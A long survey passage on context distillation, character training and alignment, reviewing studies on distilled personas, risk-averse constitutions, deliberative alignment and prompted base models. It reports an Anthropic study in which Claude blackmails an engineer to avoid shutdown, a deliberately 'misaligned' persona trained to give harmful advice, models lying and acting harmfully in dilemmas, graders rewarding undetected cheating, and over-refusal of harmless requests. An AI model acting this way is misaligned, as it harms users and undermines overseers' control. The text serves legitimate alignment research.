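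Training on one narrow set of inputs can damage behavior on others. After distillation, the same model's average on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, fell from 38.3 to 34.0 percent. The researchers then filled half of each training batch with unrelated instructions, for which the distilled context should make no difference. The student had to match the original model on these instructions, and neither model received a document. The average recovered to 37.2 percent, while performance on the documents fell by about a point or less.

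A shortfall could also mean that the adapter is too small to hold the context. Charakorn and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate this explanation from poor coverage, using short passages and questions from the SQuAD reading test. When they distilled a passage using the test question itself, a rank-8 adapter recovered 98.8 percent of the performance of a model with the passage in its context. It recovered 50.6 percent with 20 generated questions and 65.0 percent with 100. The adapter therefore had room for any one answer but lacked training that made every part of the passage retrievable.

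### Whose text the student learns from

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, on-policy training usually did better than off-policy training. It led by 1.5 to 5.3 points on the medical prompt, depending on the model, and by up to 2.4 points on the moderation prompt, where one comparison was a near tie. It also did less harm to performance on other tasks. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned the moderation prompt from a larger teacher, the on-policy student kept its accuracy on medical questions and scored about 4 points higher on them than the off-policy student.

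These comparisons change both who writes the training text and the direction of the divergence, since the off-policy method used the forward divergence and the on-policy method used the reverse. Kujanpää and colleagues changed only the direction, and the prompted model always wrote the answers. The forward divergence scored higher on all four document sources, by 1 to 3 points with each divergence at its best settings and by much more with sharper probabilities. If the same holds for system prompts, the advantage of on-policy training comes from training on the student's own text, not from the reverse divergence. It may not hold, however, because learning facts may be a special case.

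An off-policy method can also give the student some practice at recovering from errors. Kujanpää and colleagues had the model write its training answers at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random and garbled some passages. This did no harm because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities at each point, not from the garbled words. Where an answer had gone wrong, those probabilities could show the student how to recover. Ordinary fine-tuning got worse with such answers because it trains the student to reproduce every word, including the garbled ones.

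On-policy training is also limited because the teacher can only give feedback on what the student writes. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, sorted math problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts without help. They then gave a teacher useful hints in its context and trained students on-policy and off-policy. On-policy distillation worked better on problems the model already solved more than 60 percent of the time. On problems it had never solved, the hints still helped the teacher a great deal and off-policy students learned much of the benefit, but on-policy students hardly improved. The same happened on new problems of that difficulty.

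Hao and colleagues' proposed explanation is that an answer has to be learned in order, because the teacher can't score a continuation of the new answer until the student writes its beginning. They checked this with invented facts, such as the name of a made-up person's coach, whose answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. Off-policy students learned all the lengths quickly. On-policy students learned the 4-token answers first, then the longer ones in order of length, and were still behind on the 32-token answers when training ended. The refusal example suggests a further cause, since the reverse divergence barely pushes the student toward an option it almost never takes.

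The proposed remedy, localized context distillation, combines the two methods. The student writes an answer, and a prompted copy of the same model finds the stretch where the answer went wrong. The teacher, with the relevant hint in its context, rewrites only that stretch, starting from the student's own words, and the student trains on the rewritten part. Compared with the strongest alternatives, this improved performance by 5.65 percent on math and 7.46 percent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. It also changed fewer weights, and by smaller amounts.

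For alignment, what the model already does without the prompt therefore matters. On-policy training is well suited to distilling a prompt that makes a model refuse more often when it already refuses sometimes, because this only shifts the balance among existing behaviors. A prompt that supplies facts or procedures the model would never produce unaided is harder to distill, and the easy transfer of a safety prompt is little evidence of how well such content would transfer.

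### What the prompt did for the teacher

Distillation has no source of correct answers apart from the teacher, so a prompt that doesn't improve the teacher's answers leaves no improvement for the student to learn. On each of ten tasks, Snell and colleagues measured how much explanations of right and wrong answers improved the teacher, and how much a student improved by distilling them. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.75. This figure is rough because there were only ten tasks, and half were picked because the explanations helped the teacher most on them.

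Within a single training set, examples tend to be more useful when the context changes the model's predictions more. Kujanpää and colleagues divided a set of training answers into fifths by the initial KL divergence between teacher and student, and trained a separate student on each. On the newspaper questions, the student trained on the fifth with the smallest divergence reached 66.8 percent accuracy, compared with 84.1 percent for the fifth with the second-largest divergence and 79.8 percent for the fifth with the largest. The researchers note that these are only correlations.

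Adding context can make a model less accurate. Ye and colleagues wanted a model to learn from its past attempts at math problems. Putting the raw attempts in its context lowered its accuracy from 75.1 to 70.5 percent. When the model first wrote down general lessons from the attempts, such as looking for repeating patterns in remainders, the lessons raised accuracy to 77.4 percent, and a student distilled from them reached 79.7 percent. The lessons came from an 8-billion-parameter model, and smaller models did worse with them in context. But the smaller models improved when they were trained to match the large model while it read the lessons. They were also learning from a more capable teacher, so their gain doesn't measure the effect of the lessons alone.

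The teacher's mistakes transfer along with its successes. Snell and colleagues distilled prompts that changed individual facts and told the model to leave unrelated facts alone. On rephrased questions about the changed fact, the prompted teacher preferred the new answer 73 percent of the time and the student 79 percent. The student also learned the teacher's tendency to overapply the edit, and did so more often. On related facts that should have stayed the same, the original model was right 80 percent of the time, the prompted teacher 58 percent and the student 48 percent.

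Students can also pick up habits that only make sense with the context present. After Kujanpää and colleagues distilled the newspaper articles into a model, they asked it when an executive took charge of a company. It gave the right year but began with "According to the text", although the prompt did not include the article.

### Stopping early and talking for longer

The effect of a distilled prompt grows gradually during training. When Bhargava and colleagues distilled an instruction to always be sad, the negative tone of the answers rose smoothly from the original model's level to the prompted model's. When they stopped a run early, the resulting "half-baked" model wrote moderately sad text rather than switching between cheerful and miserable answers. Developers can therefore adjust the strength of the effect by choosing when to stop training, a control that a written prompt lacks. This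 works less well for facts. In preliminary tests, models half-baked on news sometimes made up related information.

In the experiments on newspaper articles, the student got 58.5 percent right after 15 minutes of training, 87.8 percent after an hour and 93.0 percent after two and three-quarter hours. A modest transfer score may therefore reflect a short run as much as a limit of the method. The addition experiment provides less clear evidence of this. Snell and colleagues tried to distill addition into TK-Instruct with three passes over 10,000 sums mixed into a much larger set of other tasks. The student's accuracy rose only from 1 to 17 percent, while its teacher had 97 percent accuracy with a scratchpad.

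The teacher is usually a frozen copy of the original model, but Ye and colleagues also tried using the student's own changing weights, with the context added, as the teacher. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the student succeeded 53.9 percent of the time with the frozen teacher and 18.8 percent with the changing one. Training with the changing teacher sometimes became unstable after a number of steps, so training it for longer does not reliably help.

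Even a student that matches its teacher on short answers can differ from it in a long conversation. A system prompt's influence tends to fade as a conversation grows, possibly because the model attends less to the prompt as other text accumulates. Bhargava and colleagues measured how well models kept to an assigned persona over many turns and found that prompted models drifted from it, while distilled models stayed nearly constant. Putting the prompt back into a distilled model's context often strengthened its effect further.

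Bhargava and colleagues treat this steadiness as an advantage, which it is for a developer who wants a stable persona. It also shows that prompted and distilled behavior can differ without any attack or unusual request. The difference makes sense because a prompt acts through text at the start of a growing context and competes with everything after it, while an adapter changes how the model processes every token.

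### Predicting the weight change

Charakorn and colleagues replaced the separate training run for each context with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Their system, Doc-to-LoRA, passes a document through the frozen language model, collects the activations at each layer and converts them into a rank-8 adapter for that layer. The language model then answers questions using the adapter instead of the document. They trained the 309-million-parameter hypernetwork on about 3.2 million documents, most of them web pages with ten generated questions each. The training loss was the forward KL divergence between the model's output distributions with the document and with the adapter.

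Once trained, the hypernetwork handles a new document in under a second. On SQuAD, it reached 82.5 percent of the performance of a model with the passage in its context. In a smaller comparison on 100 passages, it reached 86.6 percent, while ordinary distillation on 100 generated questions reached 65.0 percent and took more than ten minutes per passage. The researchers acknowledge that much longer runs of ordinary distillation would probably overtake it. They think the hypernetwork does well because training on millions of documents substitutes for training on many questions about one document.

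The activations can come from a different model. In one test, the researchers trained the hypernetwork on text alone to read the activations of a model that handles both text and images. They then showed photographs to the image-and-text model and used the adapters the hypernetwork produced in a text-only model. The text-only model picked the correct subject from ten choices 75 percent of the time.

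Doc-to-LoRA reached only about half of in-context performance on two of three sets of long documents, though the hypernetwork had never trained on documents that long. It also did badly when the context was unrelated to the question. When the researchers replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model with that sentence in its context scored 0.201 on Rouge-L (on a scale from 0 to 1), ordinary distillation scored 0.211, and Doc-to-LoRA scored 0.096. The researchers suspect that it had learned to assume every question would be about the distilled text, because every question in its training was. This is a serious problem for system prompts, which have to keep working when requests are unrelated to them.

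Doc-to-LoRA also produces the adapter for each layer independently. CLIK, the system in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, generates all the layers' adapters together. It combines the frozen model's activations from every layer into one representation of the document, then builds the adapter from small blocks of weights that exchange information within and across layers. It answered questions about documents better than earlier hypernetworks did, but worse than a model with the document in its context. It also worked in multi-turn conversations without being trained on any. Interventions on the generated adapters showed that the information from the document was concentrated in a small, specific part of the adapter, which implies that much of the rest varied little between documents.

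## Distilling values and character

Most of the prompts distilled after 2021 described tasks or facts, so researchers could check the student against an answer key. Character has no such key, because a developer who wants a candid assistant wants it to be candid even in situations that nobody wrote down. Companies call instilling such traits character training, and they often start from a constitution, a written description of the values or character they want a model to have. Context distillation is a natural way to apply a constitution: a teacher model answers as that character would, with the constitution in its prompt, and a student model learns to give such answers without it.

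### Eleven personas for three small models

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. Most of the personas describe a manner, such as sarcastic, poetic, remorseful or nonchalant, but three concern values. The "flourishing" assistant tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one is gentle and supportive, and the "misaligned" one gives harmful advice disguised as help. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on every persona.

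The teacher was GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answered the same requests with no constitution. Some requests came from a general collection, and others were new ones meant to bring out the traits in a particular constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The teacher's answer y⁺ was always the preferred one and the student's own answer y⁻ the rejected one. For a request x, the loss is

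L = −log σ( β [ log( p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here p₀ is the student before training, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β was 0.1. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more likely and the student's old answer less likely, relative to p₀.

This target differs from that of ordinary context distillation, where the loss is smallest when the student matches the teacher. Suppose the teacher makes a joke in 60 percent of its answers and the untrained student in 40 percent. With unlimited data and β = 1, the DPO loss would also be smallest when the student jokes in 60 percent of its answers. With β = 0.1, the change in log odds that minimizes the loss is ten times as large, which puts the student above 99.9 percent. Maiya and colleagues added a KL penalty for stability and a term that rewards giving the teacher's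 answers high probability, and both should keep the student from going that far. Even so, the trained student's character could end up stronger than the teacher's.

Because the teacher, GLM, was a different model from the student, this was not pure self-distillation. The student would have learned some of GLM's own habits along with the effect of the constitution.

In the final stage, the distilled models generated their own training data. Each model answered ten prompts about itself, 1,000 times per prompt, for example by writing a long encyclopedia-style biography that covered its beliefs and values. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. Each model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, with both speakers in character. In one, two copies of a sarcastic model had a detailed discussion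 about watching paint dry. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its 12,000 transcripts, hoping that it would learn finer details of the character than the constitution contained.

### Testing whether a persona is more than a role

Maiya and colleagues tested a model's personality through the traits it chose to adopt, because what models report about themselves corresponds only weakly to how people perceive them. A system prompt offered the model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one for the conversation without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and a judge model identified which trait it had picked. The researchers used 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A trait scored highly if the model tended to choose it over other high-scoring traits.

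Before training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and sometimes anxious. The average rank correlation between the three models' scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The scores also spread out, meaning the models had stronger preferences. Training weakened opposing traits that the constitutions never mentioned. For instance, the flourishing and loving models both became less arrogant, and the misaligned ones became more argumentative and less remorseful.

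The three students became similar, with a correlation of 0.87, but all three had also imitated the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, so it is unclear how much of the similarity came from the constitution. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to evaluate models may introduce bias and circularity.

To test whether the personas were shallow role-play, the researchers took 500 new requests and added an instruction, worded eight ways, to drop any role and answer naturally. A classifier trained on answers given without that instruction then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each answer. A wrong prediction presumably meant that the persona had disappeared. Models given a persona through a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Personas produced by activation steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly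 in Qwen. The trained models kept their personas best on average, and those trained with the extra self-written data did better than those trained with distillation alone.

This comparison is uneven. A system prompt is an instruction, and the test adds another instruction that cancels it, so a prompted model that drops its persona is doing what the user asked. The trained model has no role in its context to drop. If training has changed its default character and someone asks it to be itself, staying in character also complies with the request. Prompted and trained personas do behave differently under pressure, but this could be because they have different triggers. The cancelling instruction might switch off the mechanism that the system prompt switched on, while training keeps the same mechanism on permanently in the trained model.

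In another test, the original model answered a request in its usual helpful style, and a trained model took over when the user asked to hear more. Models trained with distillation alone often continued in the style of the earlier, out-of-character answer. The classifier's F1 score, which measures how reliably it recognized the intended persona on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for Llama after distillation alone and 0.95 after the full method. The score rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

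The context can still override a distilled character, but it did so less after more training. Maiya and colleagues credit the introspective content of the additional data. But that data also increased the total amount of training, and a sixth of the transcripts were long conversations, which might have improved results on a test of second turns regardless of their topic. The researchers suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the data to identify the cause.

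The judge also rated the fully trained models more coherent than the same models with a system prompt, in 89 percent of comparisons for Llama, 93 percent for Qwen and 57 percent for Gemma. The small prompted models tended to overact. This doesn't show that the trained students beat their teacher, GLM, because they were compared only with prompted versions of themselves.

The researchers report little or no effect on general ability, except with the misaligned persona, whose constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice. With that persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 67.4 to 53.9 percent. The results for the benevolent personas are a bit more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. With both the flourishing and the loving constitutions, Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA and gained more than ten on Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous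 pronouns.

### A character with a number attached

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) studies risk aversion, a trait with a precise target, unlike sarcasm. The work is motivated by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill's argument that risk aversion could make misaligned AI systems safer. An AI that cares only about expected gains might gamble on seizing vast resources, and nobody could afford to pay it not to, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a modest payment for cooperating.

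The target was a utility function that economists call constant absolute risk aversion. For a change of x dollars in the agent's wealth,

u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01 per dollar

A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−e^(−1)) + 0.5 × (−1) ≈ −0.684. A sure payment of s dollars is equally good when e^(−0.01s) = 0.684, which gives s = −100 × ln 0.684 ≈ $38. The agent should therefore prefer the flip to a sure $37 but prefer a sure $39 to the flip, although the flip pays $50 on average.

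Utility can never rise above zero, and a gain of $1,000 brings it to −0.00005, so very large prizes add almost nothing. The agent should take a sure $3,000 over a 10 percent chance of $100,000, but it should also take a 75 percent chance of $600 over a sure $5. A model that always plays safe or always gambles therefore misses the target.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 versions of a constitution around this function, each with 8 to 13 first-person statements. The versions differed in how many worked examples they had, whether they listed values along the utility curve, and whether they were declarative ("I am risk-averse") or procedural, with steps to follow whenever a decision involves the model's own resources. Three control constitutions described a risk-neutral character, a risk-seeking one, and the keeper of a small-town mineral collection with no stated views on risk.

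Unlike the persona study, this one distilled a model into itself. One copy of the weights served as the teacher when the constitution was in the system prompt and a LoRA adapter was off, and as the student when the adapter was on and the constitution was absent. Training was on-policy and used the reverse KL divergence. At each of 500 steps, the student wrote four answers to each of 32 open-ended situations, such as deciding whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one with a 20 percent raise, and the teacher scored every token. The training included no reward for making the right choice and no menus of gambles.

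In the main test, Dhoot and colleagues gave two Qwen models and two Gemma models 600 such menus at three levels of stakes. One menu offers an agent with $70,000 a choice between an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000. In both cases, the agent otherwise loses everything. The risk-averse choice lowers the chance of losing everything from 22 to 14 percent, but it also lowers expected winnings by about $665,000.

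| Model | Untrained, no constitution | Average of 12 students | Best student | Average of 12 prompted teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 48.7% | 53.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 77.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 68.6% | 90.5% | 86.5% |

(Percentages of risk-averse choices.)

With the constitution in context, the four models were almost indistinguishable. After distillation, the Gemma models kept most of the effect, while the Qwen models kept only a small part of it. The controls confirm that Gemma's gains came from the constitution's content. The risk-seeking version brought the Gemma models' scores to around 3 or 4 percent, and the mineral collector control left them much closer to their starting values.

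How well a model followed a text in its context did not predict how well the same training would move that text into its weights. But the difference between model families may simply reflect which parts of each model the adapters covered. The adapter did not fit the structure of many attention layers in the Qwen models, so the researchers left those layers untrained. The Gemma adapters also left parts of the model untrained, but different ones. More training seems unlikely to help the smaller Qwen model, whose scores peaked after one or two million tokens and then slipped. The larger Gemma model barely changed over the first two million tokens and made most of its progress after four million.

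The wording of the constitution also made a difference after distillation that it did not make in the prompt. For Gemma-4-31B, prompted teachers chose the risk-averse option about 86.5 percent of the time whether the constitution was declarative or procedural. Students averaged 80 percent with declarative constitutions and 57 percent with procedural ones. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the model's character, whereas a rule is tied to particular situations. If so, the two kinds of constitution called for the same choices on the menus but gave the student different information to generalize from.

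### When students and teachers disagree

Training loss did not predict how closely the models matched their teachers on the menus. At the final step, Qwen3.8-27B was closer to its teacher than any other model, with a divergence of 0.010 to 0.016 per token across the 12 constitutions, compared with 0.021 to 0.025 for Gemma-4-31B. Yet it fell furthest short of its teacher on the menus. The divergence is averaged over every token in an answer about a job offer or a research budget, and most of those tokens would be the same with or without an aversion to risk.

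Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the questions in four new tests. One made the decision part of a larger task, another required the model to act through a software tool, a third gave the probabilities in words such as "likely", and a fourth had the model divide a budget instead of picking an option. A fifth test checked for excessive caution by offering gambles that a properly calibrated agent should accept. For each model, they used the student that had done best on the menus.

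| Model | Four new tests, teacher | Four new tests, student | Good gambles accepted, teacher | Good gambles accepted, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.2% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.9% | 95.0% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 73.3% | 77.2% | 57.8% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.5% | 75.0% | 100% | 0% |

Three of the four students beat their own teachers on the new tests, though only the smaller Qwen model did so by much. The Qwen students, which had seemed to fail on the menus, did better than the Gemma students. On the menus, every model had a system prompt with instructions to think briefly and give only the label of the chosen option. The new tests had no such prompt, and the Qwen students calculated at length, as the constitution recommends. Their typical answers to the budget questions ran to about 3,900 and 2,500 tokens. One possible explanation for their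 improvement, which nobody has tested, is that they learned the procedure from the constitution but dropped it when told to be quick, while a teacher with the constitution in its context was more likely to calculate anyway.

Gemma-4-31B shows the opposite pattern. Its student had the highest score on the menus, slightly above its teacher's, and would look like the most successful transfer in the study on that measure alone. But when given a budget to divide, it typically answered in two tokens and put nothing into the gamble. It also refused every good gamble that its teacher accepted. The student seems to have learned that it is cautious but stopped calculating whether caution is worthwhile.

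Training also changed preferences that the constitution didn't mention. When asked to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, Qwen3.8-27B chose the sooner reward 33 percent of the time before training and between 68 and 78 percent afterwards, depending on the constitution. On average, the students from each of the other models also shifted toward the sooner reward. Part of the change in Qwen3.8-27B came from distilling a character of any kind, since training on the mineral collector raised the figure to 53 percent. In Gemma-4-31B, the mineral collector lowered the figure slightly, so the increase there came from the content about risk. Dhoot and colleagues reported these scores only for untrained and trained models, so they don't show whether a model with the constitution only in its prompt would also choose the sooner reward more often.

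### What laboratories have published

Companies have used context distillation to train character and safety since before either study, usually as one of several stages. Anthropic's 2022 assistant started from the model distilled on the 14 sample conversations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then shaped most of its behavior. When Meta distilled a safety prompt into Llama 2, it kept an answer written under the prompt only if a reward model scored it above the answer written without the prompt, because distilling indiscriminately made the model refuse harmless requests.

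OpenAI's deliberative alignment, described in December 2024 and used for its o-series reasoning models, distills safety rules and the reasoning that applies them into a model. The model is given a request with the relevant rules, reasons about how they apply, and answers. A judge model that is also given the rules filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers that passed the filter, so that it learns to recall the rules without having them in the prompt. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, again using a judge that is given the rules.

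Deliberative alignment trains the student to write out its reasoning steps, whereas the student in Snell and colleagues' addition experiment learned to answer without the teacher's written steps. Given a dangerous request, the trained model first writes out the relevant rule and then answers with that rule in its context. Training teaches the model to recall the rule, and in-context learning may explain much of how the model then applies it. Of all the ways to train a rule into the weights, this one gives the best reason to expect that prompted and trained behavior share some mechanisms, because the trained model in effect prompts itself.

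Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, built an open pipeline along these lines for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Their constitutions had five rules. Three were about avoiding harm, being honest and not gaming evaluations. The other two, a preference for certain cheeses and a pro-American outlook, were included because the model initially had neither, which makes them easy to track. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing the rules. They then used context distillation, in which gpt-oss-20b answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, and kept only answers whose reasoning was also consistent with it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution.

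By the end of training, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, but their reasons differed depending on the constitution. A model whose constitution presented the rules simply as assigned cited the constitution, while one whose constitution derived them from American interests talked about America. So training had carried over some of the justification as well as the preference. On a test of honesty, the rate of lying fell after the documents and the distillation, then rose almost to its original level after reinforcement learning. In simulated workplace dilemmas, two of the three models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model.

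*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the most detailed account from a company. It covers staged scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases. The researchers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate fell only to 15 percent.

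The researchers then regenerated the responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, and removed the instructions before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent. The model always resisted the temptation in both datasets, so the difference can't come from what it did. With the instructions, it spent more of each response reasoning about its ethical obligations, and the student appears to have learned from that reasoning. The gain remained when the researchers cut all the datasets to the same 8,000 transcripts.

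This is about as close as any lab has come to isolating the effect of a removed prompt. But Kutasov and colleagues did not report how Claude behaves with the instructions left in place, so the result doesn't show how much of the instructions' effect remained after they were removed. They also doubted that the improvement would generalize very far, since the training scenarios resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier production model, nearly stopped blackmailing after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors.

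A less direct approach worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user asks Claude for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted an answer with supportive instructions in its system prompt, then rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in its context. Fine-tuning on three million tokens of the rewritten answers, without the instructions or the constitution, matched the effect of about 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios. When the researchers skipped the rewriting and trained on the first drafts, written with only the supportive instructions, the misalignment rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

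Anthropic also trains on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters who behave well, which together cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This differs from context distillation because the student learns from text about a character rather than from a prompted teacher's answers. Models trained this way, including Claude Opus 4.5, give somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the persona.

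Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how Claude itself uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including material for learning the document, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) reports that a user named Richard Weiss had already got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the model's system prompt. Ordinary context distillation would not teach a model to recite its prompt, because the student only learns to answer as if the prompt were there. The recitation therefore suggests that Anthropic also trained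 the model on the text itself, or on documents that quoted it heavily.

These reports omit most of the information needed to judge distillation on its own. Maiya and colleagues note that companies do not disclose full details of their character training. Anthropic has not published how much of each kind of data goes into a production model, or whether the student ever learns from a prompted teacher's probabilities as well as its finished text. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 mainly to documents, better example answers and more varied reinforcement learning, in addition to more ordinary fixes to data and rewards. Any of these could explain why a model trained with all of them behaves well. To measure what distillation contributes, a company would have to train the same model twice, with and without distillation, and put both versions through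 the same later stages of training.

Later stages of training could matter a great deal. Khursheed and colleagues collected findings from 2025 and 2026 on whether trained character survives further training, and the findings conflict. The effects of Anthropic's document training persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when developers later trained for capability. In other experiments, capability training removed some of the effects of alignment documents, or a small fraction of conflicting data erased them. A system prompt avoids this problem because a developer can add it after all training ends.

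### Weight updates that come with a text

One proposal would use context distillation to replace much of reinforcement learning, instead of only as a finishing step. When a model learns from an automated grader, training strengthens whatever the grader marks as correct, including cheating it doesn't detect. Developers can't tell from the resulting weight changes which strategies the model has picked up.

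Under the proposal, a developer would first search for written advice that raises the model's score on a task when included in its context. Other language models could run this search by making many small edits to the advice and keeping the ones that help. People would then read the advice and remove anything objectionable, and on-policy distillation would train what remained into the weights. No single text would suit every task, so training would consist of thousands of successive updates, each with a description of what it was supposed to teach. The pressure to score well would still be intense, but it would act on text that people can inspect.

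It is unclear how much people would understand from reading it. In a contest set up by the mathematician Terence Tao, competitors write a cheat sheet to help a language model decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. A leading entry has more than 40 rules. Some follow from a clear mathematical argument, but others just answer true or false based on patterns in the number and position of the symbols. Few people who read such a rule could say why it works or when it will fail. On-policy distillation also has trouble teaching a model things it would never produce unaided, which is much of what developers want from reinforcement learning.

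A deeper difficulty is that the text describes the teacher, so the proposal works only if the student turns out the same way. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiment, it sometimes did not. The constitution for Gemma-4-31B included a promise never to give up "a plainly good bet" to avoid a tiny chance of loss. In the test of good gambles, the teacher kept this promise on every question, while the student broke it on every one.

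## Recovering trained behavior with a prompt alone

Context distillation changes a model's weights to reproduce the effect of a prompt. Several researchers have tried the reverse, looking for a prompt that makes a base model, which has had only its initial training, behave like a model with alignment training. If a short prompt is enough, alignment training may have added little that the base model lacked. Askell and colleagues' 14 conversations were an early prompt of this kind, and later researchers compared prompted base models directly with trained ones.

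### From nine examples to three

A base model often responds to a question with more questions, because web pages tend to list questions together. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) gave an untuned Llama 2 examples of answered requests to imitate. The examples came from a library of 9,716 requests, each with an answer from ChatGPT. For every new request, a search system retrieved the most similar ones, about nine on average, and placed them in the context with their answers. Han used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers to 300 test requests with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

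The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 won 11.4 percent of these comparisons without examples and 78.4 percent with retrieved examples. Meta's chat version of the same model won 84.1 percent. With randomly chosen examples, the prompted model won 62.9 percent, so about three-quarters of the gain came from having any examples in the prompt. Refusals were less reliable. When a user asked for a brutal roast with swearing, the prompted model sometimes declined politely and sometimes delivered the insults. Han suspected that the retrieved examples caused this inconsistency, since only some of them contained refusals.

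*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) replaced the library with one fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL. It has a system prompt and three sample exchanges in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a list of points and a short summary. Unlike the 2021 prompt, it includes a refusal, in which the assistant declines to help torture a friend who stole money and offers advice instead.

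OpenAI models graded the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The URIAL prompt raised the average for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2.90 to 4.33, just below the chat version's 4.47. With stronger base models, the prompted version scored higher than the trained one, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for the largest Llama 2. Lin and colleagues still advised that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might need training.

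### Comparing models token by token

Lin and colleagues also looked for where alignment training changes which token a model picks. They had an aligned model write an answer, always picking the most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had picked.

For Llama 2, the token the tuned model chose was also the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the facts in an answer usually came at positions where the models agreed. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

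The researchers concluded that alignment training mainly teaches a model to adopt an assistant's style, and that the knowledge comes from the base model. This is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which another team proposed earlier in 2023 after fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 examples with good results. According to the hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training, and alignment training selects which of its existing ways of responding to use.

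The token comparison is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest. At each position, the base model is given the aligned model's answer up to that point, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking!" already shows what sort of text it is. The test therefore measures how well a base model continues an aligned answer, and it is weak evidence of how often the model would begin one. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal. In a 250-token answer, 7.8 percent is about 20 tokens, and one of them might determine whether the model refuses.

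### Rebuilding an aligned model's answers

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether a prompt could make a base model give the same answers as its aligned version. This is a stricter test than matching the aligned model's evaluation scores. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. A single answer from Llama 2 Chat tended to combine useful points that the base model spread over several answers. Most of what the chat model left out was unhelpful.

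They then tried a series of prompts on the base model, each more informative than the last. Some used the aligned model's answers to other questions as examples. The most informative also included a summary of the aligned model's answer to the very question being asked, written by GPT-4. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five answers and kept the one closest to the aligned answer. They measured closeness as

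J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

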